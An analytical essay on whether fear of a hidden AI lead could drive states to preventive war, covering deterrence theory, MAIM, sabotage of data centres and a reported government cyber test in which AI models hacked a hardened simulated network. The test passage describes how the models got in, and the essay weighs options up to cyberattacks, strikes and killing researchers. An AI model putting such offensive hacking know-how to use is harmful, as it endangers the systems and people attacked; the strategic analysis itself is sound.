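Most countermeasures work only if they are adopted before the attack. A government that doesn't know its submarines have become visible has little reason to move them. So a hidden lead would be much more dangerous than an open one. Fearon says little about this in his chapter because he mostly imagines a rival that sees the threat coming.

A cautious state can use decoys, move its launchers at random and isolate its control systems without knowing what threat it faces, and it can keep these precautions secret. A leading state that had hidden its AI would then have to worry about what its rival had hidden, such as a warhead already in one of the leading state's harbours. It could find every submarine it knew about and still not know whether there were others.

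Larger changes to the deterrent take a long time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly accelerated science, an adversary might find new ways to defeat the deterrent faster than the United States could modify it. Putting submarines in lakes would also be slow. China's Lake Qinghai has no outlet to the sea, so the Chinese navy would probably have to build or assemble its submarines on the shore.

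But delays affect the attacker as well. Even if a superintelligent AI could design an excellent drone swarm in a day, its owner would still need factories, materials and tests. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the swarm, which Fearon expects to involve thousands of further decisions and plenty of disagreement. Pimpale adds that a new weapon may require slow physical experiments to develop and may not work properly in the field.

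In the example of the two intelligence explosions, the leading state had a large advantage for only a year. An ocean-wide network of new sensors would be very hard to build in that time, and hard to hide, but the owner of new software can copy and use it immediately. A decisive capability that depended mostly on software and existing equipment could therefore arrive before a rival adapted, while one that needed a new fleet or a missile shield probably could not. AI might also speed up production, for instance by running robotic factories, but building the robots would itself take time.

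Delaney identifies a similar tension in the speed of AI progress, which could be too fast for China to notice in time or too slow for the United States ever to gain a decisive advantage. He thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, although an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could still surprise it.

### A hacking ability that arrived suddenly

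Cyberattacks are the clearest example of a capability that needs no new factories. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the hardest cyber test from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with no weaknesses planted for a model to find. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

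The results, all for OpenAI models, were:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." No model had beaten the institute's test of a small, weakly defended network until April.

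In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the models began with access to the network but no account on its protected systems, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator without being told how. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

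A jump from no successes to all successes can exaggerate the underlying change. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 80 per cent of the time would succeed about once in 87 attempts, while one that completes each step 99 per cent of the time would succeed in 82 per cent of attempts. Gradual improvement at each step could therefore make the ability to do the whole task appear almost overnight. Another test is consistent with broad but incomplete progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

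The same arithmetic could apply to a disarming strike. With 112 targets, raising the chance of destroying each one from 99 to 99.99 per cent would raise the chance of destroying them all from 32 to 99 per cent. A rival reassured by the 32 per cent figure might have less time than it thought. But the models in Zero Energy could experiment, fail and try again, whereas a nuclear attacker would have only one attempt.

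The test conditions were also much easier than those of an attack on a nuclear power. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was defending the network. Zorz adds that the network was small, it lacked some recent security updates, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The institute had also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected systems directly.

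OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal, or can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. According to Constantin, the institute thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. Even a model that met the full definition might not be able to disarm a state, because it would have to break into many different military systems, some with no outside connection, and keep them all disabled at once while people tried to repair them.

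The result is better evidence for subnuclear dominance. Fearon thinks a state could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while, if its AI could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's military communications. He does not know whether this is realistic. It looks less far-fetched after Zero Energy than when he wrote in 2025, although nobody has shown that an AI can defend its owner's networks that well.

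Publication gave defenders a chance to react. As soon as the results came out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their risks. If a state had developed the same models in secret, its targets would have kept relying on their old defences.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only state with the atomic bomb. It had developed the bomb in secret from its own public, though not from Soviet spies, and had destroyed two Japanese cities with it. The Soviet Union could not undo this finished capability by attacking the project, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In that respect, a state that gained an AI lead over a nuclear-armed rival today would be in a weaker position than the United States was then.

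The American monopoly on the atomic bomb settled few disputes with the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next three years the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it broke the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

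Historians have found no record of the ultimatum that Harry Truman later claimed had forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946. The American nuclear monopoly may have prevented a Soviet attack on western Europe, but there is no way to tell whether Stalin wanted to launch one. If it did, the bomb was more useful for discouraging a new move than for reversing one the Soviets had already made.

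Part of the explanation is that the capability was less complete than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and the bombers that went to Britain in 1948 could not carry them. The Soviet army was much larger than the forces facing it in Europe, and a few bombs could have killed a great many people without stopping that army.

The United States also didn't use its advantage to stop the Soviet bomb project, despite calls for preventive war. Under Pimpale's proposed test, a lead is decisive only if its holder has a plausible will to halt all rivals' development of stronger technology, so the American nuclear monopoly was not decisive. It ended with the Soviet test of 1949.

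An AI lead would differ from America's early nuclear lead in ways that could favour its owner. A better AI could help to design the next weapon, which a bomb could not do. A state could also run a new model on every suitable chip it already had, whereas the United States had to build each bomb separately. A leading state might also be able to disrupt its rival's AI projects with cyberattacks that killed no one, which would remove much of the moral and political restraint that made preventive nuclear war unacceptable to Eisenhower.

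If such an attack worked, it would not stay secret for long, because the rival would see its projects failing. The rival could then threaten to use its nuclear weapons, unless the leading state had also found a way to neutralise them.

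## How does fear of a hidden lead shorten a lagging state's window?

Suppose a rival is openly building a decisive capability that will be ready in 24 months, and stopping the project would take three months. The lagging state's window, the time in which it believes it can still prevent the shift in power, is then 21 months. It can spend those months on diplomacy or catching up, and it risks nothing by waiting.

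Now suppose the rival hides the project. The lagging state's analysts still expect it to take 24 months on average, but they think it could finish in any month, so the state no longer has any safe months. If the risk is the same every month, it is 1 in 24, or about 4.2 per cent. A state that waited 21 months and then took three to stop the project would have only a 36 per cent chance of being in time. Even if it acted at once, it would have a 12 per cent chance of being too late.

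### A rule for waiting

A simple rule, with invented numbers, illustrates how this changes the lagging state's decision. It uses four quantities:

- C is what acting now would cost the lagging state.
- L is what it would lose by facing the finished capability.
- b is what a month of waiting is worth to it.
- h is the chance that the rival finishes in that month.

If the lagging state acts today, it pays C. If it waits a month and acts then, it gains b, but with probability h the rival finishes first and the state loses L instead of C. Provided that L is larger than C, waiting is better only while

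b ≥ h(L − C).

With L = 100, C = 40 and b = 1, the lagging state does better to act now if the monthly risk is above 1/60, or about 1.7 per cent. A project with that monthly risk would take five years on average. The lagging state would therefore attack a hidden project at once even if it expected the project to take four years, but it would wait 21 months before stopping an open project due in two years.

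L has to cover several kinds of loss. In *Preventive War*, Levy writes that a declining state fears weaker bargaining leverage, growing demands from a stronger adversary, and having to fight later in worse circumstances.

C has to include the risk of escalation. The economist Schelling (1980, first published 1960) compares the brink of war to an uneven slope that gets steeper further down, where nobody can be sure how much more dangerous the next step will be. C can therefore be large even if both sides want to keep an attack limited. Suppose the lagging state would lose 5 from carrying out sabotage and another 700 if it led to war, and the chance of war was 5 per cent. C would then be 5 + 0.05 × 700 = 40.

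The threshold is sensitive to all these numbers:

| Change to the example | L | C | b | Monthly risk above which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 1 | 1.7% |
| The lagging state is catching up quickly | 100 | 40 | 3 | 5% |
| It expects the leading state to show some restraint | 60 | 40 | 1 | 5% |
| It has a cheap means of sabotage | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1.1% |
| It expects to lose ten times as much | 1,000 | 40 | 1 | 0.1% |
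| Acting would cost it as much as the capability | 100 | 100 | 1 | never |

Better intelligence also raises b, because another month of watching might show that there is nothing to attack. Patell and Guest hope to lower L through restraint. They suggest that rivals might stay below the threshold for preventive war if they merely became more confident that the United States would not trample them.

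The lagging state doesn't need to be sure that the project exists. If it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a secret project, and that such a project would have a 5 per cent chance of finishing each month, then h is 0.4 × 0.05 = 2 per cent. That is above the threshold, so it would attack even though it thought the rival probably had no secret project.

The rule accounts for only the next month, which works if the risk stays the same or rises. But a state that expects the risk to fall soon, perhaps because inspectors are about to arrive, may sensibly wait through a dangerous month.

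The rule also assumes that the lagging state learns at once when its rival finishes. If the project is hidden, it may not, and it could lose 40 on an attack that prevents nothing. Once it puts the chance that the rival has already finished above 60 per cent, an attack loses more than it saves on average, because it has less than a 40 per cent chance of saving 100. If the rival has a 4.2 per cent chance of finishing each month, this point comes after about 22 months without news. The case for attacking is therefore strongest at the start, when the lagging state has had the least time to check its suspicions.

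In a nuclear standoff, waiting is usually safe as long as each side can retaliate after a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that waiting is not safe in a race to human-level AI, but this finding depends on a disputed assumption about how completely the winner would dominate.

### How secrecy and haste feed each other

The leading state may expect an early attack and try to protect itself. Suppose h is 1.5 per cent, slightly below the threshold of 1.7, so the lagging state would wait. The leading state can't be sure of this, so it speeds up, which raises h to 1.8 per cent. It also hides its work better. The lagging state now learns less from another month of watching, so b falls from 1 to 0.8 and the threshold drops to 1.3 per cent. Either precaution alone would have made attacking the better choice.

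Mazarr, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. This gives the leading state a reason to hurry, so a threat meant to slow it down might make it go faster.

Secrecy can also protect the leading state, since its rival can't easily destroy something it can't find. Suppose an attack has only an even chance of working, and the lagging state loses L if it fails. Attacking brings a loss of 40 and leaves a further expected loss of 50, so the total expected loss from acting now is 90 and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. Very good concealment could therefore keep the peace. The danger arises when a rival can find the buildings but can't tell what is happening inside them, which is roughly the position of outsiders looking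 at large AI projects today.

Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of a country's AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it in a single attack, but this would also make it harder to show that there was no secret project. *Against racing to AGI* argues that making AI projects very resistant to hacking and sabotage would also be dangerously unstable, because missile strikes would be the only threat left. Attacks might become rarer, but each would be much more likely to start a war.

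A state that conceals its strength also can't use that strength to deter its rival. In the autumn of 1950, China secretly moved about 300,000 troops into North Korea, while the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, believed there were at most 71,000. China's surprise attack drove his forces back. But MacArthur had kept advancing towards the Chinese border partly because he didn't know how large the Chinese force was. Van Evera uses the case in *Military Power and the Causes of War* to show how concealment can cause a war that neither side needed.

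### Schelling's reciprocal fear

A government can also fear what its rival might do out of fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fear could turn a small risk of war into a large one. His example is a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on.

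In Schelling's first model, these fears need not build on one another. Each side gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack, −0.5 from being surprised, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has some chance of attacking through error or irrationality when it would do better not to, and both sides know these chances.

If the chance is 20 per cent for each side, a player expects 0.64 if both try to keep the peace and 0.4 if it attacks, so neither attacks. If the chance is 80 per cent, the figures are 0.04 and 0.1, and both attack. The switch comes at 50 per cent, with no range in between where fear spirals gradually. Below 50 per cent, each side can see that the other has no good reason to attack in self-defence, so the fear of being feared gives neither a further reason to attack. Above it, both attack at once.

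Fear builds up if it changes how likely each side is to attack by mistake. A nervous burglar is more likely to pull the trigger, which makes the householder more nervous too. Schelling shows that calm and rational governments can behave the same way if their warning systems are imperfect. Such a system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise will act on weaker evidence. Its rival then has more reason to fear an attack launched by mistake, so it lowers its own standard of evidence too.

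The size of the effect depends on how strongly each side reacts to the risk that the other will attack. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5 per cent plus half the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 10 per cent. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 50 per cent.

A lagging state watching for a hidden AI lead can miss a real one or see one that doesn't exist. If a company stops releasing its models, it may have built something decisive, or it may only be improving its filters against misuse. A frightened lagging state will be quicker to assume the worst, and the company's own government may respond by guarding the project more closely.

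Schelling also finds that if two governments were equally likely to attack for other reasons and had to have identical warning systems, both would prefer an agreement to have none. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because nobody can observe how much evidence another government will demand in a future crisis. The result also applies poorly to AI, because in Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that gave up watching would encourage its rival to build in secret.

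### How a small chance of an aggressive rival can spread

Schelling assumed that both sides knew the basic chances of an attack. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modeled governments that know their own preferences but not their rivals'. Almost every government in the model would most like neither side to buy new weapons, but would arm if it were worried enough that the other side would. A few would arm whatever the other side did.

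Suppose that 1 per cent of possible governments would always arm, and that another 2 per cent would arm if they saw even a 1 per cent chance of facing an armed rival. At least 3 per cent will then arm. Governments that would arm at a 3 per cent chance will therefore arm too, which raises the figure again. If there are no gaps between the governments' thresholds, this continues until all of them arm, so under some conditions an arms race is certain even though almost no government wants one.

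Talking can break the chain, even though neither side can enforce a promise. Baliga and Sjöström find that when governments that would always arm are rare enough, there is an outcome in which exchanging messages cuts the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

The most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both send a friendly message, the aggressive ones because they hope to keep their rival unarmed. The governments in between mainly want to do whatever the other side does, so they send a hostile message. This makes the rival more likely to arm, but it removes their uncertainty about what the rival will do. Because these governments don't send friendly messages, two governments that exchange them are very probably both peaceful and can safely stay unarmed.

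The same reasoning can apply to starting a war, but talk is useless if striking first brings such a large advantage that a government would attack even a peaceful rival. Baliga and Sjöström also note that talk can't solve the problem of a faulty warning system. Both limits matter for AI. Even if leaders convinced each other that they didn't want a war, the lagging state could still fear what would happen once the leading state finished building its AI.

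Baliga and Sjöström's later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), shows that fear does not always make states aggressive. In its model, each side can challenge the status quo and leave the other to concede or fight, as Russia did in Crimea. Fear drives aggression when a conflict would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. When a conflict would be very harmful, states challenge each other because they are not afraid enough and expect the other side to back down, so making conflict more harmful can make it more likely.

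Fear seems more likely to drive aggression when a state can sabotage data centres with little harm to itself than in a confrontation between nuclear powers, which looks more like a contest over who will back down. But Baliga and Sjöström note that even very destructive conflicts can produce a spiral of fear if the players expect surprise attacks that lead straight to war, with no chance to concede. A lagging state that expected a rival to use an AI lead to disarm it without warning could be in that position.

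### Van Evera on windows

Schelling's burglar and householder are both tempted to shoot first, but in an AI race the lagging state is more tempted than the leader. A leading state that expects its advantage to grow would usually rather avoid a war until it has finished, so fear is more likely to make it hide its work and speed up than attack. Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes an advantage from moving first, which tempts both sides, from a window, which mainly tempts the side in decline. Powell traces both to the same commitment problem.

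Van Evera thinks Schelling's spiral almost never happens, perhaps because governments seldom see themselves as threats and so don't expect others to fear them. Traces of it appeared before the Six-Day War of 1967, when two Israeli officials warned that Egypt might attack because it expected Israel to. But a leading state that can't imagine why anyone would fear its AI project is also unlikely to do much to reassure its rivals.

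Van Evera takes windows more seriously. A declining state may attack, but it may also take greater diplomatic risks because a war now seems less bad than a war later. He cites American policy in the 1950s as an example. A state lagging in AI might similarly start with threats or small acts of sabotage and end up in a war it had not planned.

States facing a closing window also cut diplomacy short. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted bases in Finland before Germany could turn east. It broke off talks and attacked before the Finns understood that refusing would mean war.

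The Cuban missile crisis shows how extra days can help leaders find a better option. For the first three days, most of President Kennedy's advisers favoured an air attack on the Soviet missiles. They turned towards a blockade only on the fourth and fifth days, and took about another week to see that a promise not to invade Cuba might end the crisis. If Kennedy had believed that the missiles could become unstoppable at any hour, he might never have reached that solution. In the rule for waiting, b has to include the chance of finding a solution nobody has thought of yet.

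Van Evera also argues that real windows are rare, though states often perceive them. He quotes the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who thought that preventive war usually meant committing "suicide from fear of death". According to the publisher's summary of Van Evera's book *Causes of War*, policymakers also often believe in other conditions that make war more likely, such as an advantage in striking first, when those conditions don't exist.

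Some of the states he discusses really were losing ground. Japan was running out of oil in 1941, but attacking the United States made its position much worse. In the rule's terms, Japan was right that L was large but badly underestimated C. A lagging state could make the same mistake about AI, or it could fear a lead that did not exist. The second error would be hard to correct, as it was over Iraq in 2003.

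According to Van Evera, the effects of believing that conquest is easy include larger windows, tighter secrecy, less willingness to negotiate, and faits accomplis that are more frequent and more likely to cause war. Governments that expect AI to make conquest easy may therefore start behaving this way before anyone has built a decisive capability.

### No clear moment to attack

Uncertainty could also make governments complacent. Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders with no experience of superintelligence or concrete evidence about it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This could make them underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but it would also make preventive war less likely. In the rule, such a government would set both h and L close to zero, so it would see no reason to attack even if its rival were about to finish.

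A government that took the danger seriously would still have to decide when to act. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold in a rival's AI development at which an attack would be justified. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. He also expects many of its benefits to take years to become advantages. If he is right, no single month would bring a decisive loss, and the lagging state could keep adapting.

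He also argues that neither the United States nor China seems to expect a sudden, decisive moment. American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that this could change if a clear threshold appeared. The sudden success of OpenAI's models in the Zero Energy hacking test is a reason to take that possibility seriously, at least for individual skills.

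The lack of a threshold can also raise tensions. In earlier work, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that if states threatened to attack each other's AI projects, each would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". Neither could tell when the critical moment had come, so each might read too much into an ambiguous sign.

In the example, waiting is better if the monthly risk is below 1.7 per cent and attacking is better if it is above, but no intelligence service could tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent. A government that can't measure the difference might put off the decision month after month, because only an attack requires an order. But it might also decide because of something that has little to do with the project, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a new leader who trusts the rival less.

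## Would a state that fears a hidden lead attack early?

A government that feared a hidden lead would probably try spying and sabotage long before it bombed a data centre. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider war over AI unlikely in absolute terms. But if mild measures fail, a government may try harsher ones, and it may know very little about the project it wants to stop.

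### From catching up to bombing

The mildest response is to develop AI faster. This threatens nobody directly, but it is expensive, it tempts both sides to neglect safety, and it leaves the rival's project untouched. It also helps a state only if it has enough chips to catch up.

Theft carries more risk, though governments routinely steal one another's secrets without going to war. A stolen model can shorten the lead, and stolen test results can show whether a lead exists. A government whose spies found nothing alarming might see no need to attack, but incomplete evidence of an alarming project might make it more frightened than before.

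Covert sabotage is the mildest form of preventive attack. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Around 2009 and 2010 it wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. Iran didn't go to war over the attack, but it replaced the machines within months and kept enriching.

Sabotage of an AI project might do more harm by creating doubt. Delaney points out that China could plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States afraid to use it for anything important. His list of possible actions also includes untraceable physical damage to data centres and, as a more severe step, frequent assassinations of leading researchers.

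An open cyberattack gives up secrecy but can be larger than a covert one. It would break no strong taboo, because states already attack one another's computers often. But Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. The rival's AI might also be better at catching intruders than the attacker's AI was at breaking in. The attacker's chances would then shrink as the rival's lead grew, which gives a lagging state another reason to act early.

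Missile strikes on data centres are more violent still. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. These were wartime attacks in countries without nuclear weapons. A peacetime strike on American or Chinese soil would be far more dangerous. Delaney's list goes on to nuclear attacks, and he thinks each step up is much less likely than the one before.

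Even a successful strike would only buy time. Suppose that a state's AI computing power doubles every year. If an attack destroys half of it, the state loses a year. But suppose its algorithms also become four times as efficient every year. Its AI then improves eightfold, or by three doublings, and the same attack costs it only four months. The table shows how the delay grows with the damage:

| Share of computing power destroyed | Delay if only computing power grows | Delay if algorithms improve too |
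|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 13 months |

In the example with better algorithms, the attacker would have to destroy about 65 per cent of the computing power to delay the project by six months. The actual delay could be longer, because the attacked state would have fewer chips for the experiments that produce better algorithms. It could be shorter if that state's government took over chips that companies were using for ordinary business. And if the project had already finished a dangerous model, a copy stored somewhere else would survive the attack.

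### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) believe that the prospect of such attacks already restrains the leading states. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If one state alone controls superintelligence, it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control of the superintelligence, everyone is in danger. Its rivals have a reason to stop it in either case.
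2. AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, by means that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.
3. Rivals will therefore sabotage any aggressive bid for dominance, and a state that expects this has little to gain by making one.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave this way. They also think the safest available path is for the great powers to advance slowly under the threat of sabotage, and they recommend it. Delaney separates the prediction from the recommendation, which readers have often confused.

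MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A state with hidden submarines can retaliate after a surprise attack, so it doesn't need to know about the attack in advance. Sabotage has to happen before a rival finishes building the capability, so the other side has to notice the project in time. MAIM is therefore closer to the peaceful outcome in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a state does not arm because it expects its opponent to notice before it finishes. If the opponent probably won't notice, the threat deters much less.

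Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised related objections soon after the paper appeared. They argued that an attacker would face too many targets and have poor intelligence about them, and that its threats would not be credible.

The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to stop. AI computing power is still concentrated in fairly few places, and Delaney adds that the United States would need a lot of time and money to move its projects underground or spread them out. China could use that time to catch up, so the threat might slow the United States even without an attack. But this applies mainly to the largest projects, and an attacker that destroyed the biggest sites could easily miss a secret project in a medium-sized one.

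Delaney is more optimistic than the RAND critics about intelligence gathering. He expects China to follow American AI closely, because it has capable spies and American companies probably can't keep them out. But he notes that stealing a project's current results is much easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do, so a government could know a rival's models accurately and still misjudge the danger.

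China's hardest problem would be making a threat to attack American data centres credible. An attack could lead to war with the United States, so American leaders may doubt that China would go through with it. China has also issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. Delaney suggests that China could make its threat more believable by beginning with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, and leaving time to negotiate before each harsher step.

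Critics have also asked what would trigger an attack. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, the original paper does not define its red line precisely. Hendrycks later gave an example on social media of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he described as the most credible path to superintelligence.

Hendrycks also published a longer reply to critics with Adam Khoja, which Delaney drew on when he collected the arguments on both sides. One argument for MAIM is that a vague red line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

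The aircraft analogy works only if somebody can see the aircraft. From outside the building, thousands of AIs doing research would look much like thousands of AIs doing anything else. Secrecy also weakens the strategy of starting small, which takes time. A lagging state that thought its rival might finish in any month could feel unable to spend several months on warnings. MAIM is therefore more plausible for large, visible projects than for a secretly built lead.

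Delaney has estimated the chances, starting from his 70 per cent for China expecting to be disempowered. If it did, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives the United States a 60 per cent chance of backing down. The chance that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance of a confrontation in which neither side has yielded. China would carry out effective sabotage with a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the United States would then refuse to back down 40 per cent of the time. These are one analyst's judgements, and Delaney notes that they depend on one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate.

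His case for American restraint is that the public would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But giving in to sabotage could look weak, which would help those who wanted to fight.

China might also have less to fear from a decisive American lead than Delaney first estimated. Even if the United States were certain to win, it might not think defeating China worthwhile if doing so would put a few American cities at risk or divert resources from an enormous economic boom. But this would do little to reassure a Chinese leader who remembered how often the United States had pursued regime change elsewhere. Russia could be even more willing than China to attack, because it has little hope of competing in AI by other means.

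In 2025 Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford published an article titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney's 25 per cent estimate is consistent with that view, but it still leaves a substantial chance that sabotage would shape the race.

### When a preventive attack is most likely

Burdette and Demelash approach the question through the causes of preventive war in general. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they use:

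- the characteristics of the shift in power that a government expects, such as its size and speed
- how effective its options for preventing the shift are
- how much those options would cost
- whether it thinks that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

They find the risk higher when leaders believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is highest when leaders also expect rapid change and think the first state to get AGI will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a lagging state can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

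Secrecy lets a government imagine a larger and faster shift in power than the evidence would justify, and it can make the rival look more hostile. But it also makes an attack less likely to work, so the danger is probably greatest after a partial leak has convinced the government that a hidden project exists.

All four variables also depend on what leaders believe. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders need to understand how powerful AI may become in order to prepare for it, but that understanding may also make them more willing to attack.

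In their RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The danger may therefore come more from the leading state than from the lagging one.

Their variables suggest two reasons for this. A state that already had AGI would know what it could do, while a lagging state would have to act on a forecast. The leading state could also use its AI to find targets and defend itself, so it could attack more effectively and with fewer losses. However, the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and rejected calls to preserve it by force. There are no wars over AGI to study, so Burdette and Demelash reached their conclusion by thinking through three scenarios, and one historical parallel can't confirm or refute that conclusion.

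Rendall and colleagues also doubt that states would go to war over AI. They find it hard to imagine either of the two leading countries, both of which have nuclear weapons, attacking the other over "ostensibly harmless activity". A data centre is not obviously threatening in the way that a missile base in Cuba was in 1962.

They make an exception for a government that faces the prospect of a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Such a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's best AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

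Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction won't attack because of a theory, but they might change their minds quickly if a stolen document showed AI systems rapidly improving themselves. A secret project could therefore reduce the risk of war for months and then cause a crisis when news of it got out. The rival would have little time left to respond and no experience of anything similar.

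Taiwan could make such a crisis worse. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its own territory. Delaney notes that attacks on data centres would seem less extraordinary if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. A government might then bomb an AI project it would have tolerated in peacetime.

### The United States as the frightened state

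*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, reverses the usual roles by making the United States the state that might act against a rival's project. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, recommends that the United States rehearse how it could halt a Chinese AGI project and when it should try. He also wants it to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China builds AGI first.

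Stokes accepts Epoch AI's estimate that American models are months ahead of China's. But he worries that China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough", for instance in robots and other systems that learn by acting in the physical world. The United States could therefore lead on every public chatbot test and still fear a different kind of Chinese project.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which the United States is the hypothetical "laggard state" and tries to sabotage China's AGI. Stokes, the former official, thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also discusses military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including before China has finished building it. The French website Developpez.com reports in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration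 Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* that he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

These options are somewhat at odds with the rest of Stokes's analysis. He argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength to become dominant, and that this might be too expensive or fail. If he is right, the United States would often have time to respond after a Chinese breakthrough, which weakens the case for attacking before one.

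He also warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable. An American president could then order a strike without knowing whether it was years too early or already too late. Stokes wants agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to decide what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Setting that standard calmly and in advance could prevent a mistaken attack. But China would have good reason to hide its data centres better if it learned of detailed plans to bomb them.

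William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be extremely reckless to strike Chinese data centres over how China might or might not use them in the future, and warned that this could start a war between two nuclear powers. His comments appear in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article from Guancha (观察者网), a nationalist Chinese news site.

The Guancha article condemns the proposal and argues that competition in technology is no reason to declare war. It acknowledges that a think-tank study is not American policy, but says that discussing such strikes openly still damages relations. The article is a news site's commentary and should not be read as a statement of what China's government would do. It also does not address the question American analysts ask most often, which is how China would react if the United States seemed about to gain a decisive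 advantage.

China's response would depend partly on how seriously it takes AGI. According to an article in American Affairs, the most influential Chinese view treats AI as a general-purpose technology, much like electricity. On this view, a country gains most by using AI widely, and there is no single moment at which a rival wins. Another group aims for AGI but expects it to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, and tends to doubt that larger language models will lead to it.

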